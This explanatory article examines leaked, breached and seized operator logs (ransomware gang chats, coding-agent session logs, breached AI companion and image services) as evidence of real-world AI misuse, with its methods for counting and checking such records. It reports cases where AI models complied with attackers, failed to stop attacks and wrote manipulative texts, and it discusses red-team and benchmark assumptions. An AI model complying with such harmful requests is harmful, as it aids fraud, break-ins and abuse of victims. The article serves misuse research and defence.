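# Leaked and seized operator logs as evidence about real-world AI misuse

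## What operator logs are and how they come to light

An operator log is a record that a computer system keeps of how people use it. It contains the prompts they typed, the replies they got, the commands that ran, the accounts involved, and sometimes the messages colleagues sent each other. The operator is whoever runs the service or operation that produced the record, which may be an AI company with millions of customers, a criminal group, or one attacker with a rented server. Operators keep these logs for ordinary reasons, such as billing or resuming earlier work, and seldom expect outsiders to read them. But some logs do reach outsiders, and much of what researchers know about AI misuse comes from them.

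Misuse here means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. If AI agents cause harm without any human's bad intent, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes it as malfunction instead.

### Why researchers want them

Other evidence on misuse is patchy. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of fraud, blackmail and sexual abuse involving AI-generated content, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, and victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it. Surveys help a little. In one survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. That figure covers only victims who know what happened and are willing to say so, and it doesn't identify who made the images or with what tool.

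Benchmarks and red-team tests measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that testers give a model, and a red team is a group of people who test a system by acting as its attackers or abusers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates what a tester can conclude when a model gives no harmful answer to any of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark. If the prompts count as independent trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model's rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This bound applies to the prompts people really send only if someone can show that they are like those in the test.

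Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and a second benchmark with 9,089 real queries from ordinary chatbot use. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur points out that a comparison with what attackers type would be more important, because benchmark prompts could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble real attacks. Researchers would need a large public collection of real adversarial traffic to make that comparison. Kaur ranks building one above enlarging the benchmarks but knows of none so far, which leaves operator logs as the nearest substitute.

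### How the logs surface

A chat service keeps conversations on its own servers. A coding agent, an AI tool that writes code and runs commands on a computer, also saves a record of each session on the user's machine. Anyone who gets into the machine can usually read these session logs. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the logs are unencrypted plain text and include anything that passes through a tool, such as a password that a command prints. Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default, and users can shorten that period or switch the logging off. In *Blacklight*, Kramer (2026) catalogued what four coding agents leave on a computer and found login tokens, project lists and permission settings alongside the session logs.

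The best-documented way operator logs reach outsiders is accidental exposure. An exposed database is one that anyone online can reach because somebody misconfigured access to it, whether or not anyone stole the data. Attackers make this mistake as well as companies. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, collected a large number of prompt logs from attackers' machines. Nick Biasini, its senior technical leader, explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the attackers had put the files online through their own security lapses. In a variant described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the owner of a hacked server found the intruder's working folder on it and gave researchers a copy.

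Whoever finds an exposed server can see everything on it, and strangers may have found it before the researchers did. On another attacker's open server, The DFIR Report (2026) found logs indicating more than 900 successful break-ins, along with stolen credentials and collections of data about particular victims. Publishing the full contents of such a server would expose the victims again, so researchers publish only selected excerpts and counts.

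In a breach, someone breaks in and takes the data, as a hacker did in 2024 at Muah.ai, an AI companion service. The thief has all the stolen data, and so does anyone they sell or give it to. This often includes journalists, whose accounts are what the public reads. Because a criminal has handled the data, someone also has to check that it is complete and unaltered.

An insider leak comes from someone who already had access, such as an employee or a gang member who has fallen out with the others. If the leaker posts the files openly, outside researchers can read the same material as the first analysts and check their work, which is rarely possible when logs come to light in other ways. The leaker still chooses which conversations and months to release.

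Police obtain logs by seizing a phone or server, or by getting a court to order a company to hand over an account's records. Investigators and prosecutors see the material, and defence lawyers see at least what the prosecution must disclose. Everyone else depends on what the court papers quote, which may be only a few lines if the defendant pleads guilty.

The last route is release by the provider, the company that runs the AI service. A provider abuse record is the company's file on an account it has flagged, investigated or banned. Normally only its own staff see the whole record. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Staff summarised each account's activity, then extracted the attack techniques from these summaries and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods cyberattackers use. The published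 totals are therefore two steps removed from the logs. They also cover only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, according to its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

Some outsiders can have more access than the public but less than the company's staff. In the case described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), WhatsApp provided the lead and OpenAI passed further signals to industry partners and authorities, while the public got a case study.

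A provider can sometimes see an operation's internal documents. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes members of one influence operation asking ChatGPT to write and polish their internal work reports. But a provider may see only part of an operation, because the people behind it may use different companies' models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes.

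### A session log, field by field

The log below is invented and far shorter than a real one. It covers one request to a coding agent.

| Field | Invented entry | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | An e-mail address at a small design firm | Which login the tool used | Who was at the keyboard |
| Time | 3 March, 02:14 UTC | The order and pace of the work, if the clock was right | When the activity began; where the person was |
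| Prompt | A request to test 40 staff logins on an online shop | What somebody asked for, and in which language | Why, and whether the shop had agreed to a test |
| Reply | The model agrees and describes a script | That the model was willing | Whether the script works |
| Tool call | The agent runs the script | That an attempt took place | Whether it succeeded |
| Result | One login accepted | How the shop's system responded | What the person did next; whether anyone lost anything |

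The account field in a log is weak evidence of who was using the tool. Axios reported that some of the attackers in the Talos logs seemed to be using companies' compromised AI accounts. In the 14-company case, according to Help Net Security, the copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer, and a résumé the intruder had asked Claude to edit pointed to him. An attacker's language is also limited evidence of identity. Cisco Talos was confident that one attacker spoke Turkish, less confident that he or she lived in Türkiye, and would not infer nationality.

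Analysts seldom rely on the time field alone. CloudSEK, a security company, dated one operation to 10–28 July 2026 by combining session logs with file modification times and the server's list of typed commands. Automatic deletion can also mislead analysts. If entries are deleted after 30 days, the oldest surviving one may mark only the point where deletion stopped.

Prompts are also easy to miscount. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, a developer's notes on the files, describes each line as a separate record with a type, a time, a session number and a pointer to the previous message. Lines of the type "user" hold either something a person typed or tool output returned to the model, so counting them all as human messages gives too high a total. Kramer had a similar problem with the first version of the Blacklight software, which counted agent messages together with human ones and inflated the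 count for Claude.

Intent is even harder to establish, because security testers whom companies pay to break into their systems make much the same requests as criminals. Cisco Talos often could not tell whether a person was working for a client. One Brazilian Portuguese speaker's files included test spreadsheets and a report in a security company's name, as well as signs of activity that looked unauthorised.

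The reply field in a log shows how a safeguard performed. A safeguard is anything meant to stop misuse, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans. In most of the Talos cases, the models' safeguards failed. But a compliant reply does not show that anyone used it. In one set of logs, a model had drafted a series of manipulative marketing emails, and Talos could confirm that the drafts existed but not that anyone had sent them.

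Tool calls and results come closer to showing what happened, though any count depends on what is being counted, such as targets or victims. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them.

Establishing harm usually requires a second record from another source. Cisco Talos could confirm that one illicit cryptocurrency-mining scheme earned money because logs from the mining pool showed payments to the attacker's wallet. The attacker's recovered AI conversations did not link the model to the mining tools. Session logs also don't record uplift, meaning how much more the person achieved with AI than they would have without it.

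### What red teams assume

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red for the enemy. The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s. In AI, the term now mostly means structured attempts to make a model produce something harmful, usually under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation.

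Somebody has to decide what kind of enemy to play. A red-team assumption is a belief about who misuses AI, for what and how, that testers build into a test. Often it stays unstated, but automated testing forces it into the open. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes software that generates sample sessions, harmless and harmful, for training a misuse detector. It starts from a goal and a computer environment. The researchers can then vary the user's persona and how hard that user pushes, as well as the model, the agent software around it and the length of the session. Each choice is an assumption about real abusers, and most tests make five kinds:

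- Who the abuser is. The usual figure is an outsider. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts overlook insiders, and that most testing is in English.
- What the abuser wants, for instance a piece of forbidden information, or control of somebody's server.
- How skilled the abuser is. Real attacks, Majumdar and colleagues observe, are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers.
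- How the abuser works: in a single conversation with one model, say, or over weeks with several models and ordinary hacking tools.
- What counts as success. A test may score one harmful answer as a success, or require the agent to finish a whole task.

The last of these can change a result without any change in the model. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's published safety results for Claude 2, an early model. Testers gave it 328 prompts and judged that four had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal, or about 1.2% of prompts. But they had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated because the published results don't include the number of bad responses.

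## Leaked chats and business records of criminal groups

Criminal groups keep customer databases, pay records and internal chats, much like other businesses. Researchers were studying leaked records of this kind a decade before ChatGPT, and their methods for checking and counting such material apply equally to evidence about AI misuse.

### Before AI

In *PharmaLeaks* (2012), McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined three Russian programmes that sold medicines online without prescription. Independent advertisers, many of them spammers, brought in customers for a commission. After the owners of rival programmes fell out, people on each side hacked the other, and the stolen records spread to journalists, police and researchers. The data covered more than $185 million in sales. The researchers had the full database for two of the programmes, GlavMed and SpamIt.

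Data that surfaces in a feud may be fake, so the researchers checked the databases against orders they had placed with all three programmes during earlier studies. Every order was there with the right details. They also found chat messages with instructions for an employee to pay a particular advertiser, and matching payouts in the accounts. They conceded that a forger could still have altered selected records.

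The raw tables needed a lot of cleaning. SpamIt's database held 1,145,521 customer records, many of them test accounts or abuse typed in by people sick of spam. Keeping only customers whose payment had gone through left 693,319, and merging repeat buyers left 535,365, so a simple row count would have more than doubled the number of customers.

The databases also let the researchers check a method they had used to estimate sales from outside. They would place two orders some time apart and see how far the order number had advanced. Many order numbers belonged to abandoned or rejected orders, so true sales volume was 8 to 35% lower than the method predicted. The revenue estimates were closer because the researchers had also assumed an average order of $100, when the real averages were $115 and $135, and the two errors partly cancelled out. They could not have known about either error without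 the leak.

Other researchers studied booters, which sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks that flood a website or connection with traffic until it stops working. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy) analysed leaked and scraped data from three large booters. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) used records from another, vDOS, from before and after a campaign to cut off its payments. vDOS earned over $597,000 in two years from 915,000 attacks, or about 65 cents per attack.

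Santanna, Durban and colleagues compared 15 leaked databases in *Inside Booters* and found that more than half of paying customers had spent $5 or less. But some of the records were unreliable. At one service, 277 users had launched attacks but only 80 were recorded as having paid, probably because someone had deleted payment records. Two other services shared 90 identical records, and their first attacks happened at exactly the same time, so at least one had copied its database from elsewhere.

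The largest leak of this period came from Conti, a ransomware group that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment for the key. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, someone published about 168,000 of the group's internal messages. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, searched the leaked chats for Bitcoin addresses and found 666. They read the ten messages before and after each mention and labelled the address by its use, such as salary, reimbursement or ransom payment. One annotator was a native Russian speaker who knew the criminal slang. To check consistency, three people independently labelled the same 100 posts. Their agreement was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

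Only five of the addresses had received ransoms, worth $3.4 million in all. The rest were still useful, because Bitcoin transactions are public and the researchers could trace the money backwards. They looked for addresses that met three conditions:

- Money from the address had reached one of the leaked addresses, directly or through others.
- Over 99% of its funds had come from a low-risk exchange, or from a group of addresses that had often paid Conti before.
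- The payment had then split in a round percentage, such as 20% and 80%, as happened when Conti shared a ransom with an affiliate, the freelance attacker who had carried out the break-in.

This turned up 75 more addresses and $83.9 million in likely ransoms to Conti and its predecessor, Ryuk. The public dataset the researchers started from listed $17.1 million. The method probably misses some payments, since only 17 of the 32 already known Conti ransom addresses showed the split.

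### Black Basta and ChatGPT

The Conti chats end months before ChatGPT's release. The first big ransomware leak to cover the period after that release came on 11 February 2025, when someone using the name ExploitWhispers published about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a group led by a former Conti member. The messages run from September 2023 to September 2024.

Nobody has publicly established who leaked Black Basta's chats. The leaker, who used the name ExploitWhispers, claimed to have acted because the group had attacked Russian banks, but the security companies Trellix and Intel 471 found no evidence of such attacks. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* thought the leaker knew enough to have belonged to a team with access to the chat. An outsider would have had to hack the server or trick a member.

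Most public information about AI in these messages comes from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they describe. Several of them also print the messages, so readers can check the companies' descriptions, which sometimes claim more than the messages support.

The group's leader, GG, bought paid ChatGPT accounts on an online marketplace and occasionally shared the logins with colleagues, according to Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks*. Abnormal Security's *Exploring Black Basta’s Use of Generative AI to Supercharge Cybercrime* calls the accounts stolen. The messages it prints include an account listing and a link to the marketplace, but neither shows how the seller got the account. In another of the messages, a colleague replies that he doesn't need it yet because he has nothing to ask.

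The clearest case of actual use dates from February 2024. A member had connected to an employee's computer while the employee was using it, and the employee panicked and opened a chat. The member got ChatGPT to write a reassuring letter about a technical check, sent it, and told colleagues that the employee had calmed down. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the exchange, including the letter.

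Other messages show only an intention to use ChatGPT. In April 2024 a developer whose program wouldn't run wrote that he would ask ChatGPT, and GG told him to go ahead. Trellix writes that the developer used ChatGPT to diagnose and resolve the fault, but the published excerpts end before any answer. GG also told a programmer to try using ChatGPT to rewrite the group's malware in another programming language, because security software had begun to detect it. The excerpts include no rewritten code.

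Successive accounts of one message have made stronger claims about how the group used AI. In May 2024 GG asked Tinker, who negotiated with victims, to collect contact details for people at a company, "for flooding and calling". Tinker replied that he mainly used LinkedIn and old spam lists, and added that "with new gpt this all gets automated". He may have meant a tool he already had, or only what the new model would make possible. Yoshikawa and colleagues present the message as an attempt at automation. Abnormal Security writes that the group had integrated OpenAI's service into its research on targets. Vectra AI later described Tinker as automating spam and cold calls as well, although GG had mentioned flooding and calling only as the purpose of the list.

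In October 2023, GG also told colleagues to find out where to get WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that criminals could buy. Abnormal Security calls this a "pursuit" of the tool, but quotes no message showing that anyone obtained it.

### How much of the work involved AI

Group chats have a big advantage over an AI company's files on banned accounts, which cover only people who used AI. A group's chats also cover matters such as password guessing, office rent and quarrels, so a researcher could in principle count how often AI comes up and estimate how much it mattered.

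Nobody appears to have published such a count for Black Basta, but the available hints suggest that the share is small. Yoshikawa and colleagues list rapid adoption of generative AI among their main findings, but spend four pages on it in a report of more than 270. Page counts depend on what analysts find interesting, and new technology usually gets more attention than its frequency of use justifies.

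SpyCloud's *Exposed Credentials & Ransomware Operations* comes closer to measuring Black Basta's work, using keyword frequencies to chart how the group's methods changed. The group relied at first on botnets, networks of infected computers, and moved in 2024 towards guessing passwords on internet-facing devices. That July its remaining leaders were buying 1,000 servers for this purpose. SpyCloud's analysts divided the messages into 24-hour blocks and had a language model extract the relevant details from each.

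Someone could count AI mentions in much the same way, but would face several problems:

- Spelling. Members wrote "chat gpt" in Latin letters, in Cyrillic and in a mixture of the two. In Abnormal Security's copy of Tinker's message, "gpt" has become "PNG", which a search for the usual names would miss.
- The unit of analysis, meaning what the researcher counts. The developer's exchange with GG about the broken program takes up ten messages, and one of them names ChatGPT. That is 10% of the messages but the whole of one conversation.
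- The denominator, the total against which the researcher sets the mentions. Yoshikawa and colleagues work from about 200,000 messages and SpyCloud from 180,000.
- Changes over time. A single percentage for the whole year would hide any rise or fall in AI use.

In *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026) merged rapid back-and-forth between two people in the Conti chats into single conversations before analysing who talked to whom. They compared two-week windows and found four distinct phases. Contact patterns had an average correlation of 0.43 between windows in the same phase and 0.09 between windows in different phases. So it makes sense to estimate AI's share separately for each phase.

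They also found that the busiest members appeared early in every phase, while less active members kept appearing until its end. A leak covering a few months will therefore include most of the busiest members but miss many of the less active ones. If the two groups used AI at different rates, the estimate of AI use would be wrong.

Even a perfect count would measure how much of the conversation is about AI, which may differ from how much of the work involves it. A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT no longer needs to ask a colleague, so heavier use of AI could mean fewer messages about the same task.

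### The Gentlemen

In May 2026, chats from another ransomware group, The Gentlemen, appeared on underground forums. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) ranks the group as the world's second-largest ransomware operation and dates the messages from November 2025 to April 2026. The group's administrator acknowledged a leak, and Check Point Research obtained what seems to be part of it. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) counts 3,366 messages, about a sixtieth of the Black Basta total. One person could read and label them all by hand. Ransom-ISAC judges, with moderate to high confidence, that the group is a successor to Black Basta.

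By then AI had a larger part in at least some members' technical work. One member, zeta88, said he had "vibe-coded" a control panel in three days, meaning he described what he wanted and an AI wrote the code. He added that people still had to understand the output and correct it by hand. KELA describes the group's use of AI as practical and selective, with members preferring different models for different jobs, using them to look up technical details, and discussing models without safeguards.

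Vectra AI compared these chats with Black Basta's and concluded that ransomware groups had begun using AI in ransom negotiations. It quotes zeta88 telling a colleague to have GPT or Claude play the negotiator and write the messages. This is good evidence that a member recommended the practice, but a single message can't establish how many negotiations the group ran this way.

### Talk and use

People in group chats boast and drop plans without saying so. Cloudflare's *Black Basta’s blunder* examined the web domains mentioned in the Black Basta group's messages and found that many had never been used. Another archive, from the extortion gang Silent Ransom Group, appeared online in October 2026. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) found that it mixed apparent records of real extortion with abandoned plans, boasting and violent fantasies.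 The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis was able to link cryptocurrency addresses from the archive to known extortions, but would not vouch for everything in it.

Claims about AI use are harder to check than claims about money or domains, because there is no public record of ChatGPT queries. OpenAI might be able to match a message to an account, but outsiders can't.

Chats can also understate the use of AI, because somebody who works with a chatbot all day has little reason to tell colleagues about every prompt. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes exposed servers that affiliates of those two groups had used for attacks with AI. Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026) reports that the seven servers held 8,257 AI messages, more than twice the number of messages in The Gentlemen's leaked chats. The two collections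 cover different groups of people, so the ratio means little, but anyone relying on the chats alone would have missed most of this activity.

Black Basta's messages are also old, ending in September 2024, before coding agents were common. Members who used ChatGPT mostly wanted text or code to use themselves. A low count of AI mentions would be evidence about ransomware work in 2024. By November 2026, however, the group behind Aur0ra ransomware was giving stolen passwords to AI agents and letting them move through victims' networks, according to *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026). Later that month, LeMagIT's *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA* (2026) added Rhysida to a growing list of ransomware brands whose affiliates carry out attacks with AI.

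## Breached databases of AI image, companion and chat services

The databases of AI services record customers, who are far more numerous than the career criminals in leaked gang chats and use the services for all sorts of reasons. An image generator stores prompts and pictures. A companion service, whose chatbots play a friend or lover, may store months of conversation, and a general chat app stores whatever users ask. Several of these companies have left their storage open to the internet, and hackers have broken into others.

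### From open storage to press report

The case of GenNomis, a South Korean image generator, followed a typical course. The service offered face-swapping and "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. By early March 2025, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler had found its database online without a password. Fowler (2025) reported in *Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach* that it held 93,485 files, some of them images and others text files with prompts and links to the results. He examined a limited sample and wrote to the company, which closed public access but never replied. Several days later, its websites went offline and the database disappeared. The story came out on 31 March.

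Evidence from breached databases is lost at every stage, starting with storage, because outsiders find only what the operator kept in that location. Fowler saw no user data at GenNomis, so the files could have come from dozens of customers or tens of thousands. The face-swap folder was gone before he sent his notice.

Researchers find open storage by scanning the internet for known configuration mistakes, so a company that avoids those mistakes never enters the sample, however its customers behave. The mistakes are common, though. An independent researcher who goes by Harry found the database of Chat & Ask AI, a popular chat app, open because of how the app used Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. Harry then tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same fault in 103 of them, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. These scans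 miss leaks further down the supply chain. The security company Dragos looked for such leaks in 2026 by planting traceable secrets in prompts, according to BagheeraAltered's *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (2026).

The largest loss of information usually occurs when somebody reads the files. Fowler gives no sample size for GenNomis and does not explain how he chose which files to open. He does not download the databases he finds or take screenshots of images that might be illegal, partly because the law limits what anyone may do with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He writes that nearly all the images he saw were explicit. That may well be true of the whole database, but nobody else can check it or turn it into a percentage.

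Notifying the operator protects the people in the files but also ends the research, because afterwards only the operator can count what the files contain or find out who else accessed them.

Press reports then tend to overstate the finding. A summary labelled as AI-generated in the OECD's *Exposed AI Deepfake Database Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2025) says GenNomis exposed over 90,000 explicit AI images, but that total included text files, and Fowler had opened only some of the other files. His next big find was a database used by the image generators MagicEdit and DreamPal. Fowler's *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* (2025) reports that it held 1,099,985 records and that nearly all the files in another limited sample were pornographic. SAN's *Unsecure database exposes 1 million pornographic AI images, deepfakes* described the whole million as "mostly pornographic".

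Deletion, the last step, prevents later researchers from recounting the material. After a breach, however, stolen copies keep circulating. In 2026, someone posted the database of MyLovely.AI, an "AI girlfriend" service, on a dark-web forum. It contained 113,000 explicit prompts, nearly 70,000 of them with a user ID, according to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users*. Anyone with a copy can count the prompts properly, but can also blackmail the people who wrote them. Linklaters' *The muah.ai data breach* mentions reports of extortion after the earlier theft at Muah.ai, including attempts to make victims compromise their employers' systems.

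Newsrooms and security companies did the original reporting and research on the other main cases. The news site 404 Media reported on Muah.ai, Chat & Ask AI and Secret Desires, an erotic chatbot and image generator. Mashable's *'Spicy' AI chatbot and image generator left millions of photos exposed* (2025) retells the Secret Desires story. Cybernews's research team found the open storage of 302.ai, which gives customers access to many developers' models, and Tech Times' *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) gives the details. The security company UpGuard (2025) published a study of leaking servers.

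| Service | Made public | Size | What outsiders examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.ai | October 2024 | 1.9 million email addresses, with prompts | The stolen data, which a hacker brought to 404 Media |
| GenNomis | March 2025 | 93,485 files | A limited sample (Fowler) |
| Servers running llama.cpp | April 2025 | 117 servers showing prompts | 952 messages from two servers (UpGuard) |
| Secret Desires | November 2025 | Nearly two million images and videos | Files in open cloud storage (Mashable) |
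| MagicEdit and DreamPal | December 2025 | 1,099,985 records | A limited sample (Fowler) |
| Chat & Ask AI | January 2026 | 300 million messages | One million messages from 60,000 users |
| 302.ai | October 2026 | 17.6 million files | File types and sizes, and the contents of some chat logs (Tech Times) |

### UpGuard's count

UpGuard's study covers the least data in the table but is the most informative about method, because the company sorted what it collected and explained how. In March 2025 its researchers scanned for servers running llama.cpp, free software for running downloadable AI models on one's own machine. The software can publish a debugging page that shows the prompts sent to the model, though its documentation strongly advises against enabling that page in a live service. UpGuard found about 400 servers at any given time, and anyone could read the prompts on 117 of them. The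 researchers only read the pages and never sent a prompt.

| What the page contained | Servers |
|---|---|
| A stock question for testing models | 50 |
| No prompt | 44 |
| Other tests and harmless text, such as quiz questions | 20 |
| Long erotic role-play | 3 |

UpGuard describes the servers in the third row only as "a handful", so the figure of 20 comes from subtracting the other figures from the total. Few of the 117 servers seemed to be in real use, and the three with by far the longest prompts were all running sexual role-play.

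Two of those three received new prompts often, so UpGuard checked them every minute for 24 hours and collected the prompts they displayed. It removed duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text. That left 952 distinct messages, about 40 an hour. UpGuard then counted messages as one scenario if their first 100 characters matched, because the instructions describing a scenario's characters usually begin there. Of the resulting 108 scenarios, five (4.6%) involved fictional children aged 7 to 12.

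Reading the page once a minute probably undercounts messages, since one prompt could appear and be replaced by another between readings. The 100-character rule can both undercount and overcount scenarios. WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) quotes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a chat, that sets up a role-play between "Josh and the described characters". The sentence containing that phrase is 99 characters long. If it opened the prompt, all the scenarios Josh built on the same template would count as one, even with different characters. Another user's copy of an identical scenario would count as new because the name differed.

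The 4.6% is also a share of scenarios, and UpGuard does not report how many of the 952 messages belonged to the five scenarios involving children. The longest scenario had 150 messages, so those five could account for between five and 750 messages, or 0.5% to 79% of the total. The number of people is also unknown, because the data contained no usernames and one person can run many scenarios or many people can use the same one. Greg Pollock, UpGuard's director of research, told WIRED that the servers probably belonged to individuals or small projects. The messages were in at least five languages.

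The two servers also cannot represent privately run AI in general. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 public-facing language-model services in an internet-wide scan covering 15 software frameworks. UpGuard counted around 20,000 exposed servers running Ollama, which is similar to llama.cpp but more popular, and could not read prompts on them as it could on llama.cpp servers. It watched the two servers because they were busy, and they happened to be running erotic role-play. The result is good evidence that some people use private models for sexual role-play involving children, but very weak evidence of how many do.

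### Sexual images of real people

An image service can store a user's uploaded photograph alongside the picture the AI made from it, so its records can identify the victim as well as the request. Many of the nearly two million files exposed at Secret Desires showed private citizens. Users had turned ordinary women's yearbook photos into pornography, according to 404 Media's podcast *A Massive Breach Reveals the Truth Behind 'Secret Desires AI'*. The files reportedly also included people's workplaces and universities, according to the AI Incident Database's *Secret Desires* entry. Such files are stronger evidence than most prompts because they show that the user had a real person in mind.

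A leak of two million files may involve far fewer than two million victims, because one photograph can produce hundreds of pictures and some files may show nobody real. For example, PetaPixel's *AI Image App Leaks 1.5 Million User-Generated Photos* (2026) reports that an ordinary photo-makeover app leaked about 8.27 million media files, including 1.5 million images and 385,000 videos that users had uploaded. Uploads therefore made up less than a quarter of the files, and even that count would overstate the number of people if users uploaded several pictures of themselves.

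Consent is harder to establish from files alone. Fowler saw apparently unaltered pictures of real people in the MagicEdit database and assumed they had not consented, but he explicitly said he was not claiming this. Some may have been customers experimenting with pictures of themselves. A yearbook photo makes this less likely, because someone had to look up the person first.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, or to threaten to. Proving either would require a record from outside the breached database, such as a post or a message to the victim.

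Even the operator's identity can be uncertain. The MagicEdit database contained the name and watermarks of SocialBook, a marketing company, and Fowler notified both MagicEdit and SocialBook. But in his published report, he names DreamX as the operator of MagicEdit and DreamPal and describes SocialBook as unaffiliated. MagicEdit also promised in its privacy policy not to save users' faces to the cloud, which seems inconsistent with what Fowler found.

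### Fantasy, intent and offence

Muah.ai advertised "uncensored" companions. In September 2024 a hacker who had come as a customer noticed that the site was poorly built, broke in and took its database. 404 Media reported the theft on 8 October in *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*. Many users had tried to create chatbots that would act out the sexual abuse of children, and their prompts were linked to email addresses, many apparently containing real names. *Muah.AI Data Breach*, an entry on the breach-checking site Have I Been Pwned, puts the number of addresses at 1.9 million. Troy Hunt, who founded Have I Been Pwned, wrote of "an enormous volume of requests for CSAM material" in *Weekly Update 421*.

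The 1.9 million addresses are all those in the database, so they are not a list of offenders. Most of their owners may never have asked for anything of the kind, and people disagree about what the requests prove for those who did.

Some people see role-play chats as fantasy, a way of writing fiction with a machine, and think a user's taste for a scene, however repellent, is a poor guide to what they will do. The logs give this view some support. Pollock saw signs that the characters in UpGuard's data came from companion sites where users share them, so the person chatting may not have written the description that makes a scenario look deliberate. A few users may have been curious or testing whether the service would refuse.

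Others answer that a request can be harmful, or criminal, even if the user plans nothing further. A user who gets sexual images of a child from an image generator has obtained material that is illegal in many countries. Pollock argues that language models lower the barrier to interacting with fantasies of child abuse, which would be a concern even if few users went on to commit any other offence. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, had evidence beyond prompts. Its analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material from a single chatbot site between June and early August 2025, according to the IWF's *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*. They had judged the images criminal, and the attached metadata confirmed that the images came from deliberate, explicit instructions.

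Separating what users wanted from whether they committed an offence resolves much of the disagreement. A detailed prompt is good evidence that someone wanted the material, unless the prompt came ready-made. Whether there was an offence depends on what the service returned, whether it was text or an image, and the law where the user lives. The Muah.ai prompts alone don't show whether users got what they asked for; Kotaku Australia's *AI Companion Site Hacked, Data Reveals Users Trying To Simulate Child Abuse* describes them as "trying (and possibly succeeding)". The MyLovely.AI data included links to the generated images, so an authorised investigator could have compared the requests with the results.

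An image's appearance is also a poor substitute for a legal judgment. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites an IWF investigation of a dark-web forum that found over 20,000 suspected AI-generated explicit images in one month and classed 27% as illegal under UK law. Fowler had no such legal role and wrote only of what "appeared to be" images of children.

A leaked prompt database cannot show whether people who make these requests are more likely to abuse a real child. A study would have to trace the same people in other records and compare them with similar people who had made no such request. Journalists contacted dozens of people in the Muah.ai data, including some who had written about sex with minors, but none replied, according to a Malwarebytes article reposted by Makologics.

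An operator's conduct is sometimes easier to judge than its users' conduct. Muah.ai's administrator said that moderators deleted all child-related chatbots from its public gallery and social channels. But when two people posted about an apparently underage character on the site's Discord server, a moderator told them to take it to private messages. GenNomis's written rules also banned explicit images of children, but Fowler could not tell whether it had suspended the accounts behind the images he saw, or whether those images had ever reached the users.

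### Dangerous questions and ordinary ones

The records from general chat services are very different. Chat & Ask AI, which claimed more than 50 million users, passes their questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its open database held 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. It included each user's complete chat history, with the times and the model and settings they had chosen. Harry extracted and analysed a million messages from 60,000 users. Some users asked how to make methamphetamine, how to hack various apps or how to die painlessly, and some asked for help writing suicide notes.

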